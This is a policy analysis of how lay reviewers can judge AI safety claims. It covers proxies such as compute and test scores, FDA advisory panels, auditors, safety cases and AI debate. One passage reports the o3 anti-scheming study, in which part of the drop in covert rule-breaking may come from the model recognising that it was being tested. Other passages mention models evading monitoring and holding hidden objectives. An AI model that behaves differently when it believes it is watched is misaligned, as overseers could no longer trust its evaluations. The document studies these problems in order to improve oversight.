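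Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but says it has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Loss leaves out everything a model later learns through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for solving problems. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, according to Radar Digital, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but a lower score, 137 compared with 149.

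Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers into more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. They would stay under the limit by using a method that may be riskier. The relationship between loss and capability also seems to be changing. Radar Digital reports that METR estimates OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, but measured capabilities haven't accelerated to match. Researchers don't agree on why. The two companies also calculate loss on different collections of text, so one limit wouldn't mean the same thing for both.

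Anthropic would test finished models and also measure how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI development they do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures for companies to publish: the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and what the companies use their computing power for. A combination of measures is harder to game than a single number, but OpenAI and Anthropic are proposing the measures that others would use to judge them.

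### Safety test scores

Test scores are closer than chips or compute to what a reviewer cares about, but they are easier to distort. A developer can run many tests or many versions of a model and publish the best results. Before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta privately tried 27 versions of its models on a popular leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. It advertised the score of a different version from the one it released. That leaderboard measures popularity, but nothing prevents a developer from choosing safety results in the same way.

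Tests for dangerous abilities can also mislead because the developer wants a low score. A model may fail to plan a cyberattack because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor tools and only one attempt. A developer that tries less hard to bring out the ability therefore gets a more reassuring score. Reviewers need to know how hard the testers tried, which usually means seeing the test. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the Anthropic report it examined relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's own sets of research tasks.

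METR has found a partial answer to selective reporting. When Anthropic redacted evidence from the October assessment of its research, METR used its right to disclose this and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers without access therefore know that evidence is missing, although they still can't weigh it.

Developers can also train a model on material that resembles the test. Anthropic built its June filter for Fable 5 to stop Amazon's technique. The filter's high success rate is therefore good evidence that the company fixed the reported fault, but poor evidence about unreported bypasses. Such training needn't be dishonest, since a developer ought to fix a fault it learns of, but the tester then has to write new tests that the developer doesn't see beforehand.

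Test scores are harder to trust when models can recognise tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. Engineers had to design that deception, but an AI model may learn something similar from ordinary training. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the o3 model against covert rule-breaking, then tried it on scenarios unlike those in its training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also remarked more often in its written reasoning that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself improved its behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model doesn't think it is being tested, and the score doesn't show how much. Later models have become better at recognising tests, so the same score is weaker evidence in 2026 than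 it was in 2024. This drift resembles gaming, except that the applicant need not have intended it.

A simpler problem with test scores is that models outgrow the tests. According to a text reposted by 53AI, AI systems reproduced the results of published research about 20% of the time on one benchmark in 2024 and had practically mastered it fifteen months later. The text also reports that METR put the first Mythos model at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Once every model gets nearly full marks, passing a test no longer distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before. A limit set to last two years at the earlier pace would have lasted about one.

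Even an honest, up-to-date score is hard to turn into a decision. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. The seven points between two of the Sonnet models may be a bigger or smaller advance than the seven points between two later ones. A reviewer who sets a limit at 150 can't tell from the scores whether a model at 145 is nearly as dangerous as one at 155 or much less dangerous.

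Some tests measure the danger much more directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes studies in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in success between the two groups is an estimate of how much the model helps. A reviewer can understand this result without knowing how the model works. But these studies take people, laboratories and time, and a developer may have a new model before the study ends.

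### Choosing what to count

Reviewers also rely on evidence other than numbers, such as published safety frameworks. California's law lets companies design their own safety practices and publish them in a framework, and an official can easily check that the document exists. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend this approach as a way to use companies' expertise while the state gathers evidence, provided the government can verify the companies' claims. They leave open how much detail a framework must contain. In many frameworks, the developer also decides which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without further safeguards, so a company can fully comply with a framework that requires little of it. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations that the state set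 baseline standards itself and require independent testing, which would make the document better evidence.

Credentials and track records are harder to fake, but they are evidence about people and past products, not the system under review. A company can hire a respected scientist and give them no influence. The older 737s' long record of safe flights was no evidence that MCAS was safe.

The estimates below are rough and are based on the cases in aviation, medicine and AI. How hard a number is to fake depends heavily on who measures it, and an independent tester makes faking harder in nearly every row.

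| Proxy | What it costs to fake | How fast it goes stale |
|---|---|---|
| Chip parameter | A redesign and some lost performance, as with the A800; lying about the figure is harder once a laboratory checks it | One to three years, as uses of AI change |
| Training compute | Little for a developer that distils a larger model or mislabels its computing; much more under a strict audit | About two years for a tenfold loss, if efficiency triples yearly |
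| Safety test score | Very little if the developer chooses the tests and the results; more if an outsider keeps the tests secret | About a year, or sooner if models learn to recognise the test |
| Published framework | The cost of writing a document | With each new generation of models |
| Credentials | Years to earn, but only a salary to hire | Slowly in settled fields, within a few years in AI |
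| Track record | A great deal where failures are public, as in aviation; little where only the developer sees them | As soon as the product changes in a way that matters |

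## Borrowed expertise: FDA advisory committees

The FDA can check an applicant's claims more directly than most of the reviewers described so far. Drug companies must submit their trial data, usually patient by patient, and the agency's doctors and statisticians can redo the analysis. In difficult cases, the FDA can also consult outside specialists by convening an advisory committee. Most committee votes are public, so researchers have compared hundreds of them with what the agency did next.

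### Who does what

In July 2026 a panel considered RP1, a modified virus that doctors inject into melanomas and combine with an existing drug, nivolumab. Every patient in the trial had received both, so FDA staff couldn't tell which had shrunk the tumours. *The FDA AdComm Reboot* (Rao, 2026) says that the manufacturer, Replimune, reported that 33.6% of patients had responded. Staff recalculated the figure under stricter rules and got 15.7%.

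The FDA had rejected RP1 twice before it asked the panel whether the results were "evaluable and clinically meaningful". Members voted 10 to 3 that they were, according to BioPharma Dive's *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel* (2026). The agency approved the treatment a week later, and the prescribing information lists a response rate of 24.2%.

Rao writes that the panel largely accepted the staff's criticisms of the trial. Members voted yes mainly because patients had few other options and had testified movingly, and because a randomised trial was already well under way. The staff had done the technical work, and the panel mostly added a judgement about how much uncertainty these patients should have to accept. Cancer doctors can make that judgement well because they know how such patients fare without the drug. But testimony at these meetings tends to be one-sided. People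 who would lose time or health to an ineffective drug can't testify against it, because nobody knows yet who they are.

### When the panel can't evaluate the drug either

Standing members of a committee cover a broad field such as cancer or psychiatry, and the FDA adds temporary voters who know the particular disease. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined 88 drug meetings and found that temporary members made up half of the voters. The median panel had 15 people.

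The cancer committee cast only eight or nine votes on each question in 2025, according to FDA's *Advisory Committee; Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee; Renewal* (2026), although its charter now calls for at least 13 voting members. A hiring freeze had stopped the agency from recruiting specialists in the cancers discussed that May. An FDA insider quoted in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* called the meeting "absolute chaos". BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms but to what end* reports that the committee that considered RP1 had only four standing members at the time, so temporary members must have cast most of the 13 votes. They may have known melanoma well, but a panel assembled for one meeting has little experience of how the FDA treated similar cases.

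Members usually have a few weeks to read the two sides' briefing papers and one day for the meeting, and they don't rework the data themselves. The day before the RP1 vote, the same committee discussed deramiocel, a cell therapy for heart disease in people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. BioPharm International's *FDA Disputes Capricor's Phase 3 Efficacy Claims for Duchenne Cell Therapy Deramiocel* (2026) reports that the FDA and the company, Capricor, disagreed about which version of the trial's statistical plan applied. The trial had succeeded under Capricor's version.

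Janet Wittes, a trials expert on the panel, told the meeting that the results were "very fragile" (AJMC, 2026). The panel voted 9 to 3 that they weren't substantial evidence of effectiveness, according to BioPharma Dive's *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel* (2026). A statistician can see from a briefing paper that a result depends on the choice of analysis, but will find it much harder to tell whether the underlying records are sound. When the FDA rejected deramiocel in November, it accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations", according to Wu's *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* (2026). *A Letter That Never Arrived* (Corbit, 2026) reports that Capricor disputes the agency's account of the rejection. If the FDA is right, the panel reached a sound verdict but could not have found the most serious problem.

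Conflict-of-interest rules exclude some of the people who know most. A doctor who helped run a drug's trials usually can't vote on it, and a leading specialist in a rare disease has often consulted for the few companies working on it. The FDA can grant waivers, but they can cast doubt on a panel's votes. In 2005 a panel voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx, a withdrawn painkiller, could return to the market, and 17 to 13 that a similar drug, Bextra, could stay on it. *The New York Times* found that ten of the panel's members had recently consulted for makers of such drugs. Without their votes, the panel would have opposed both drugs. This doesn't prove that money changed anyone's mind, since specialists who treat pain may have good reasons to value painkillers. The FDA asked Bextra's maker to withdraw the drug despite the panel's vote.

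In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the agency would restrict company employees from serving on its panels. Industry representatives on drug panels didn't vote, so the panels lost some knowledge but few votes. Kristina Capiak, a consultant quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*, thought the agency may also have lost specialists because of a broader tightening of the rules, when it was already short of staff.

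The FDA has paid less attention to conflicts among the people who represent patients and consumers. Millman (2026), in *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees*, describes research that found frequent ties between these representatives and groups funded by drug companies. At some meetings, more than half of them had such ties, according to *Study*, a news item from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Patient groups for rare diseases may have little other funding, so excluding everyone with these ties could leave some patients without a representative.

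### How often the FDA agrees with its panels

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) conducted the largest recent study of the votes, *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. They reviewed the minutes of all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021, then used announcements, drug labels and approval records to find out what the agency did. Of the 298 votes they could compare with a decision, 262 (88%) matched it. For votes on whether to approve a new drug, agreement depended on when they checked.

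| FDA approved the drug | After a vote in favour | After a vote against |
|---|---|---|
| Within a year | 127 of 149 (85%) | 8 of 66 (12%) |
| By November 2022 | 142 of 147 (97%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The later figures leave out eight votes that a second panel superseded. A favourable vote usually led to quick approval, after a median of 74 days. For drugs approved after an unfavourable vote, the median wait was 700 days. Companies often had new evidence by then, so the FDA wasn't necessarily overruling the panel when it approved such a drug. But it rarely called the panel back to look at the new evidence.

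*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examines 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015, including meetings on products other than drugs. The FDA departed from the panel's recommendation 22% of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the panel. Daval and colleagues seem to have found the reverse, since 20 of the 25 disagreements over new drugs in their study were approvals after a negative vote.

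Most of the contradiction disappears when both studies use the same deadline. Zhang and colleagues counted only what the FDA did within a year. A year after the votes that Daval and colleagues studied, the agency had not approved 22 drugs that panels supported and had approved eight that panels opposed, so it was stricter than the panel in 22 of 30 disagreements (73%). In the short term the FDA is more cautious than its panels, as a reviewer who expects blame for false approvals would be. It eventually approves nearly all the drugs that panels supported and a third of those they opposed.

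An agreement rate of 88% is also less impressive than it sounds, because panels and the FDA both say yes most of the time. If the FDA had approved the same share of new drugs without regard to the votes, the two would still have agreed about 62% of the time. The votes and decisions are clearly connected, but the figures don't show why. Daval and colleagues suggest that panels may persuade the FDA or predict what it was going to do anyway, or that the agency may organise a panel to favour the answer it wants.

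Agreement also doesn't show that either party was right. Panel members and FDA staff work from the same trials, so a flaw in those trials can mislead both. For example, a panel voted against the weight-loss drug lorcaserin in 2010, partly because of tumours in rats. A second panel backed it in 2012, and the FDA approved it within weeks. That vote and approval count as one of the agreements in the 88%. In 2020 the agency asked the manufacturer to withdraw the drug, after a five-year trial in about 12,000 people found slightly more cancers among those taking it.

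To measure who was right, researchers would need to follow the products for years and compare the outcomes with the votes. They could do this for drugs that reached the market, but they could hardly do it for good drugs that the FDA wrongly kept off the market. Carpenter and Ting found the same gap in their data.

### Aducanumab: approval against the panel's advice

In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because an early analysis predicted they would fail. Later data made one of them look successful. In that trial, patients on the high dose declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial still showed no benefit.

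The FDA's clinical reviewers found the successful trial persuasive, but the agency's statistician did not. In November 2020 the agency gave the panel a briefing document written jointly with Biogen and asked whether that trial, taken alone, was strong evidence that the drug worked. One member voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain. The panel then voted on whether the trial could serve as the main evidence of effectiveness, given everything else. Nobody voted yes, ten voted no and one was uncertain.

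In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab on grounds the panel had never voted on. Scans showed that the drug removed amyloid plaque, a protein deposit found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The agency treated this as a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. Accelerated approval requires only that a surrogate be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and the company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. At the panel's meeting, a senior FDA official had said that the agency wasn't using amyloid as a surrogate for effectiveness.

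A surrogate endpoint is a proxy, with the same weakness as a chip threshold. Aducanumab certainly removed amyloid plaque, but the FDA needed to know how often drugs that remove plaque help patients. Earlier drugs aimed at amyloid had failed to help patients, though most had removed much less plaque.

Three committee members resigned. One was Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who later worked with Daval on the study of votes. Another was David Knopman, a Mayo Clinic neurologist who opposed the drug's approval. The conflict rules had kept him out of the November vote because he had worked on one of the trials, although that work had also given him first-hand knowledge of the drug.

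About 40% of patients on the high dose had developed swelling or small bleeds in the brain, many without symptoms. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to pay for the drug only in clinical trials. That December, congressional investigators reported that the approval process had been "rife with irregularities", including unusually close contact between FDA staff and Biogen. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it was giving up the drug and ending the confirmatory trial.

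The FDA's view of amyloid has held up better than its handling of the case. In 2022, a trial found that a similar drug, lecanemab, slowed decline by 27% over 18 months, and in 2023 a panel voted 6 to 0 that the trial confirmed a benefit. The effect was small, 0.45 points on the same scale, but it suggests that removing enough plaque helps somewhat. The result doesn't show that the panel was wrong in 2020. Members had to judge two trials that contradicted each other, and even if the drug works, it could have lacked good evidence at the time. The trial that could have settled whether it works will not be finished.

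### MDMA: refusal on the panel's advice

Lykos Therapeutics wanted approval to treat post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) with MDMA (ecstasy) alongside talk therapy. In its second large trial, 71% of those who took MDMA no longer met the criteria for PTSD, compared with 48% of those who had the same therapy with a placebo. In June 2024 an FDA advisory committee voted 9 to 2 that the data didn't show the treatment to be effective, and 10 to 1 that its benefits didn't outweigh its risks. The FDA rejected the application that August and asked for another large trial.

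Lykos complained that few panel members were experts in the subject and that the discussion had strayed beyond the scientific material. Supporters of the treatment said much the same. Psychedelic therapy is a small field, and many of the people who know it best have worked on the trials or hope to see the treatment approved, so the FDA could hardly have filled the panel with them and still called it independent.

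A reviewer didn't need expertise in psychedelics to find the main problem. Participants can usually tell whether they have taken MDMA, so the trial wasn't really blind. When researchers asked them to guess, 94% of those on MDMA and 75% of those on placebo were right. Knowing could have raised hopes in the MDMA group and disappointed the placebo group. Symptoms fell by 8.9 points more in the MDMA group, on an 80-point scale. If hope had added four points of improvement to that group and disappointment had taken four from the other, the drug itself would have accounted for less than one point. The panel's difficulty was that nobody knows how much these expectations affected the results.

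The trials had other faults. About 40% of participants had used MDMA before, a far higher share than in the general population, and may have expected it to work. Lykos hadn't systematically recorded effects such as euphoria, though the FDA wanted that data to judge the risk of abuse. A therapist had also behaved unethically with a participant in an earlier, smaller trial, and a journal retracted three papers that used data from the site where it happened.

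Lykos's one strong argument against the FDA was that the agency had agreed to the trial design in 2017, when everybody involved knew that participants would probably recognise the drug. Experts in psychedelics might have helped the panel decide how much this mattered and whether any better design was practical, but they couldn't have recovered safety data that Lykos never collected. PTSD affects millions of Americans and existing treatments fail many of them, so wrongly refusing the drug would harm many patients. But the panel's doubts closely matched those in the FDA staff's briefing paper, and the agency might well have refused approval even without the panel's vote.

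Critics said the FDA ignored its experts on aducanumab and listened to the wrong ones on MDMA. Both panels were right that the trials were weak. If the FDA made an error on aducanumab, it was basing the approval on the answer to a question it hadn't asked its experts.

### The decline, and the agency's reasons

Advisory committees reviewed 55% of the new drugs the FDA approved in 2010 and 6% of those it approved in 2021. Daval and colleagues found that drug committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. The decline began long before the present administration, though it became much steeper in 2025.

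BioSpace, citing analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, reports that the FDA held seven advisory committee meetings in 2025 and made three decisions that went against the panel. The agency approved UroGen's bladder cancer drug Zusduri and GSK's blood cancer drug Blenrep after negative votes, and rejected Seikagaku's SI-6603 after a positive one. From 2020 to 2024, it went against its panels 16% of the time. Lizzy Lawrence (2026), in *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*, counts 14 meetings in 2025 and 38 in 2024. Her figures appear to include committees for drugs, vaccines and other products.

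Three departures out of seven are weak evidence that the FDA changed how it treats advice. If it still disagreed with 16% of votes, it would depart from at least three out of seven in about one such year in eleven. The vote on Zusduri was also close, at 5 to 4. On Blenrep, the panel had voted against two drug combinations, and the FDA approved only one of them, for patients who had already tried more treatments than the company had proposed. The drop in the number of meetings is much clearer.

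Officials gave several reasons for holding fewer meetings. George Tidmarsh, then the head of drug review, called them redundant and a lot of work for the company and the agency. In March 2026 a senior official who wouldn't be named told reporters that the committees were slow and costly and that members "do not do their homework". A government spokesman cited members' conflicts of interest. Lawrence adds that some FDA staff thought the agency had sometimes held meetings only for political cover.

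The complaint about cost applies more to companies than to the government. The FDA's renewal notice puts the cancer committee's annual cost at $286,942, including $39,090 in pay for its 13 members, or about $3,000 each. Sydnexis, which makes eye drops for short-sighted children, told Lawrence that it had spent millions preparing for a meeting in 2025. The FDA cancelled the meeting a month beforehand and then rejected the product.

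Critics care most about open meetings. Richard Pazdur, who led the FDA's cancer work for years and briefly succeeded Tidmarsh, told Lawrence that open meetings matter more when there is a risk of political influence. A company or patient who thinks the agency got a decision wrong can consult the transcript of a public panel, but has much less information after a private one. Several companies had publicly asked for a panel, even though it would add a hurdle. David Hunter, an eye specialist who advises Sydnexis, suspected that the FDA had rejected the company's eye drops because the reviewers lacked experts in the field. If he was right, the agency went without outside help in a case where it needed it.

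Makary also held a different kind of meeting, called an expert panel. In the summer of 2025, one panel discussed antidepressants in pregnancy and another discussed hormone treatment for menopause. Lawrence reports that it was unclear how the FDA chose the speakers or checked them for conflicts of interest, and many shared similar views. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research nonprofit, told BioSpace that organisers seemed not to want real disagreement. In November 2025 the government announced that it would remove the most prominent warnings from many hormone products, as most speakers on the menopause panel had urged. Whether or not that decision was right, several speakers chosen because they agree provide little more evidence than one of them would.

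### The return of the panels in 2026

The FDA resumed drug panel meetings on 30 April 2026 after nine months without one, and Makary left soon afterwards. In June a panel unanimously supported a Moderna flu vaccine that the agency had declined to review earlier in the year (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). The meetings on deramiocel and RP1 followed in July. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, had said he wanted more of them. By 30 September the agency was calling advisory committees a "cornerstone" of its work, and it announced a national search for new members (FDA, 2026).

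More meetings don't guarantee better advice. Three officials told Lawrence that the White House now had to approve new members, a decision career staff used to make. In July a panel considered four peptides, short protein fragments that wellness influencers had made popular and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had embraced. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that narrow majorities recommended letting specialised pharmacies make the peptides, although nobody had rigorously tested them for their supposed uses. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that before the meeting, FDA staff had raised internal concerns about conflicts of interest.

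The policy change may not last, since it came with a change of leaders. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported on 1 December that the agency was getting another temporary head and that some analysts expected no permanent one during President Trump's term. Whoever holds the job decides when to ask a panel for advice and can go back to asking less often.

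### Generative AI in medical devices

The FDA has also consulted outside experts about medical products that use generative AI, such as a chatbot that treats depression. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee spent its first meeting, two days in November 2024, on these products. The agency had by then authorised close to 1,000 devices that use AI, mostly to read scans, but none built on a large language model. It asked the committee to discuss in general terms what a company should disclose about its model, how to test the device before sale, and how to monitor it afterwards, rather than to vote on a product.

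These questions are hard because a chatbot can reply to any message in countless ways, whereas software that reads scans gives one of a few answers, which a tester can compare with a doctor's. The device maker may also have built its product on another company's model, in which case it may know little about how that company trained the model and may not control when it changes.

In November 2025 the committee returned to the subject with a hypothetical case, a therapy chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with depression. The panel discussed what evidence the maker should need, and the FDA then varied the case, for example by making the chatbot available without a prescription or offering it to children. This approach has an advantage over the aducanumab meeting, because the agency can settle what counts as good evidence before any company has a result to defend. Companies could then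 design their trials to that standard, and Lykos's experience suggests how much they need the agency to stick to it.

The panel's doctors know what harm to look for, such as a chatbot missing signs that someone is suicidal, and how to run a trial of a depression treatment. A 12-week trial can show how patients do with the version of the chatbot they used. If the supplier replaces the underlying model in week 13, the doctors can't tell from the trial whether the new version is as safe, and neither can the device maker unless it tests again.

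## Ways to help a non-expert reviewer decide well

In the worked model, a reviewer who knew how often safe and unsafe systems passed a test could use the result without understanding the system. Most proposed remedies are meant to put a lay reviewer in that position, by supplying someone who can run the test or by making it harder for the applicant to control its result. Others make a wrong decision easier to notice and reverse.

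### Testers on the public payroll

A reviewer with their own testers gets evidence that the applicant didn't select, and can ask the people who collected it what it means. CAISI gives the Commerce Secretary this kind of help on a very small budget.

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, nuclear plants, company accounts and radio equipment. Governments tend to do the checks themselves where the harm could be severe, the risks are uncertain and the evidence is sensitive. They leave most checks of radio equipment to private firms, because there are too many devices for officials to examine and a faulty one does little damage. Stein and colleagues think frontier AI is closer to aircraft and nuclear plants, and they want public employees to run the tests that involve national security or need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public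 supervision could audit a company's governance and run standardised tests.

This takes many specialists. Stein and colleagues assume that some audits could need up to a dozen people for a single threat, and report that technical specialists make up over 70% of the FDA's audit teams. They based their estimate of hundreds of staff on an American industry worth $25 billion in 2024, and the industry has since grown several times larger.

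The study describes what governments do but doesn't measure whether it works. It shows that a staff of hundreds would be normal for an industry this dangerous. That helps answer the objection that such a staff would be extravagant, but it doesn't establish that hundreds would be enough. The FAA had a large engineering staff and still missed the danger of MCAS because Boeing's information reached the agency in fragments.

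Government testers can also fall behind. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) support government access to models before release but doubt that CAISI has the resources to review every model developers might submit. They cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models.

A government can add capacity quickly by borrowing it from existing research centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess models for the government. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on AI developers for money. However, they depend on the agencies that sponsor them, and could find it awkward to tell those agencies that a favoured test is no good.

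### Auditors, and who pays them

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes that private auditors examine AI companies using confidential information. Its most useful idea for a lay reader is a scale of four assurance levels, showing how far the auditors relied on the company's word. At level 1, roughly the best current practice, they rely on it heavily. At level 2, which the paper recommends leading companies adopt soon, they see more confidential material and examine the company as a whole. Only at level 4 could they rule out serious deception by the company, and nobody can yet do a level 3 or 4 audit. A director who receives a level 1 report therefore knows that it would look much the same if the company had lied. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain from the proposal, though the scale makes clear how little current audits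 can establish.

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. *A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls this the main difference between the Illinois measure and the California and New York laws. The first audits may never happen, because Congress is considering a federal replacement.

That replacement is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would stop states from imposing their own audit rules on developers, and it would require two kinds of audit. In the first, an outside firm checks every year whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework. A company whose framework requires little could pass easily.

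The second kind deals with that problem. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate. The verifier would also cover models the company uses only internally, and would report at least every six months. The government would receive each report at the same time as the company, so the company couldn't ask for changes first.

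In both cases the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The FRONTIER Act forbids tying payment for the annual audit to the result, but a company that dislikes the findings can hire a more lenient auditor next time.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private firms to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

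This is the best evidence for any remedy in this section, because it comes from a randomised trial in which auditors' reports could be checked against the right answers. It transfers less well to AI, because an engineer can check an auditor's report by putting a probe in the chimney, but no second measurement will reveal whether a model has a hidden objective. Lawmakers could still copy the random assignment of auditors and the central fund, which require no knowledge of AI.

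The House bill relies on licences instead. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, likes this because Congress wouldn't have to write technical standards into law. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, adds that verifiers could compete to improve their methods while the government revoked the licence of any whose work failed in the field. Revocation would work for failures that happen often enough to expose a careless verifier, but it would come too late for a catastrophe that might happen once in a decade. The bill also lets officials revoke a licence when technology has made the verifier's methods obsolete, and they could do this before a catastrophe if they had staff able to recognise the problem. The bill shields licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed, so a verifier that approved a dangerous model would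 mainly risk losing its licence.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors" like the board that has inspected American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. That board found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it examined in 2023, even though accountants have had two decades of inspections and have a much more settled idea of what a good audit is than AI auditors do. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the board deliberately picks many of the riskier ones.

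### Arguments that a reviewer can read

A safety case organizes test results into an argument. Its main claim might be that a model won't give meaningful help to anyone building a biological weapon. Narrower claims support the main one, and evidence supports each of those. A lay reviewer can ask what would make each claim false, and can often see when a claim has no evidence behind it. METR's reviewers could accept Anthropic's conclusion about risk while rejecting some of the reasons for it, because Anthropic had set them out.

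Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Their effect is hard to measure because the industry changed its equipment and training over the same years. In a 2011 review, the engineer Nancy Leveson found little evidence of how well safety cases work. She also warned that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for reasons to believe it.

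In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot pipe, a danger that had been part of the design for decades. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the safety case had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and that everybody involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. An independent adviser, QinetiQ, had supported the sign-off without reading the reports.

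Even without engineering training, a reviewer who read the document sceptically could have asked why so many hazards were still open, but nobody with authority read it that way. The reviewer also needs someone who can point out what the document leaves out, and the applicant has little reason to provide that person.

### Paying someone to argue against approval

A second expert team could have the job of finding the best case for refusal. The reviewer would hear about missing tests and weak steps from people who know where to look. Milgrom and Roberts found that sharply opposed interests help bring out the truth, and this arrangement creates that opposition deliberately.

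In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. They hoped that a person who couldn't find the flaw in an argument could still recognise it once an opponent pointed it out.

Most of the early experiments used questions about a long story that the debaters had read and could quote from, but the judge hadn't read. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't help people answer. Michael and colleagues (2023) used longer debates between skilled human debaters, and judges chose the right answer 84% of the time. When judges instead heard from a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, they were right 74% of the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without help.

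Kenton and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, used weaker AI models as judges and found that the judges did better with a debate than with a single AI adviser on every kind of task they tried. Debate didn't always beat letting the judge answer alone, and it helped most clearly when the debaters had read something that the judge hadn't. The comparison with a single adviser is more relevant here, because most reviewers already hear from an applicant.

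Results from 2025 are also mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about Covid-19 and climate change, subjects on which many of them already had strong views. Those who heard two AI systems argue did better than those who heard one, by roughly 4 to 10 percentage points. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues studied what happens as an AI system becomes more capable than its supervisor. They tested four methods of supervision at a gap equivalent to that between two chess players when the weaker expects to score one point in 11 games. Debate succeeded about 52% of the time, which is too low for a regulator to rely on, and the other three methods succeeded less than 14% of the time.

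All these experiments used questions with known answers, and in the reading tasks the judge could trust the quotations because software checked them. That made each quotation hard information in Aghion and Tirole's sense. An opposing team that has seen only the developer's summary has nothing comparable to quote. It needs access to the model, the test logs and the results the developer left out.

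Even with access, a dishonest debater can break a false argument into so many plausible steps that neither side can find the bad one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed a form of debate that avoids this in theory, provided the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probability of each step. An opposition team with a week to read a 186-page risk report would face this problem in practice.

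A reviewer may also learn to discount a team that always says no, or may treat a one-sided question as evenly balanced because two speakers argue it. Paying the opposing team for faults that the testers later confirm should help with both problems, since the team would gain nothing from weak objections.

### Approving in stages

A reviewer can approve a system for a few users, watch what happens and then decide whether to approve it for everyone else. Drug trials work like this, and so did the limited release of Mythos 5 to selected partners. This gives the reviewer evidence from real use before most of the possible harm can occur.

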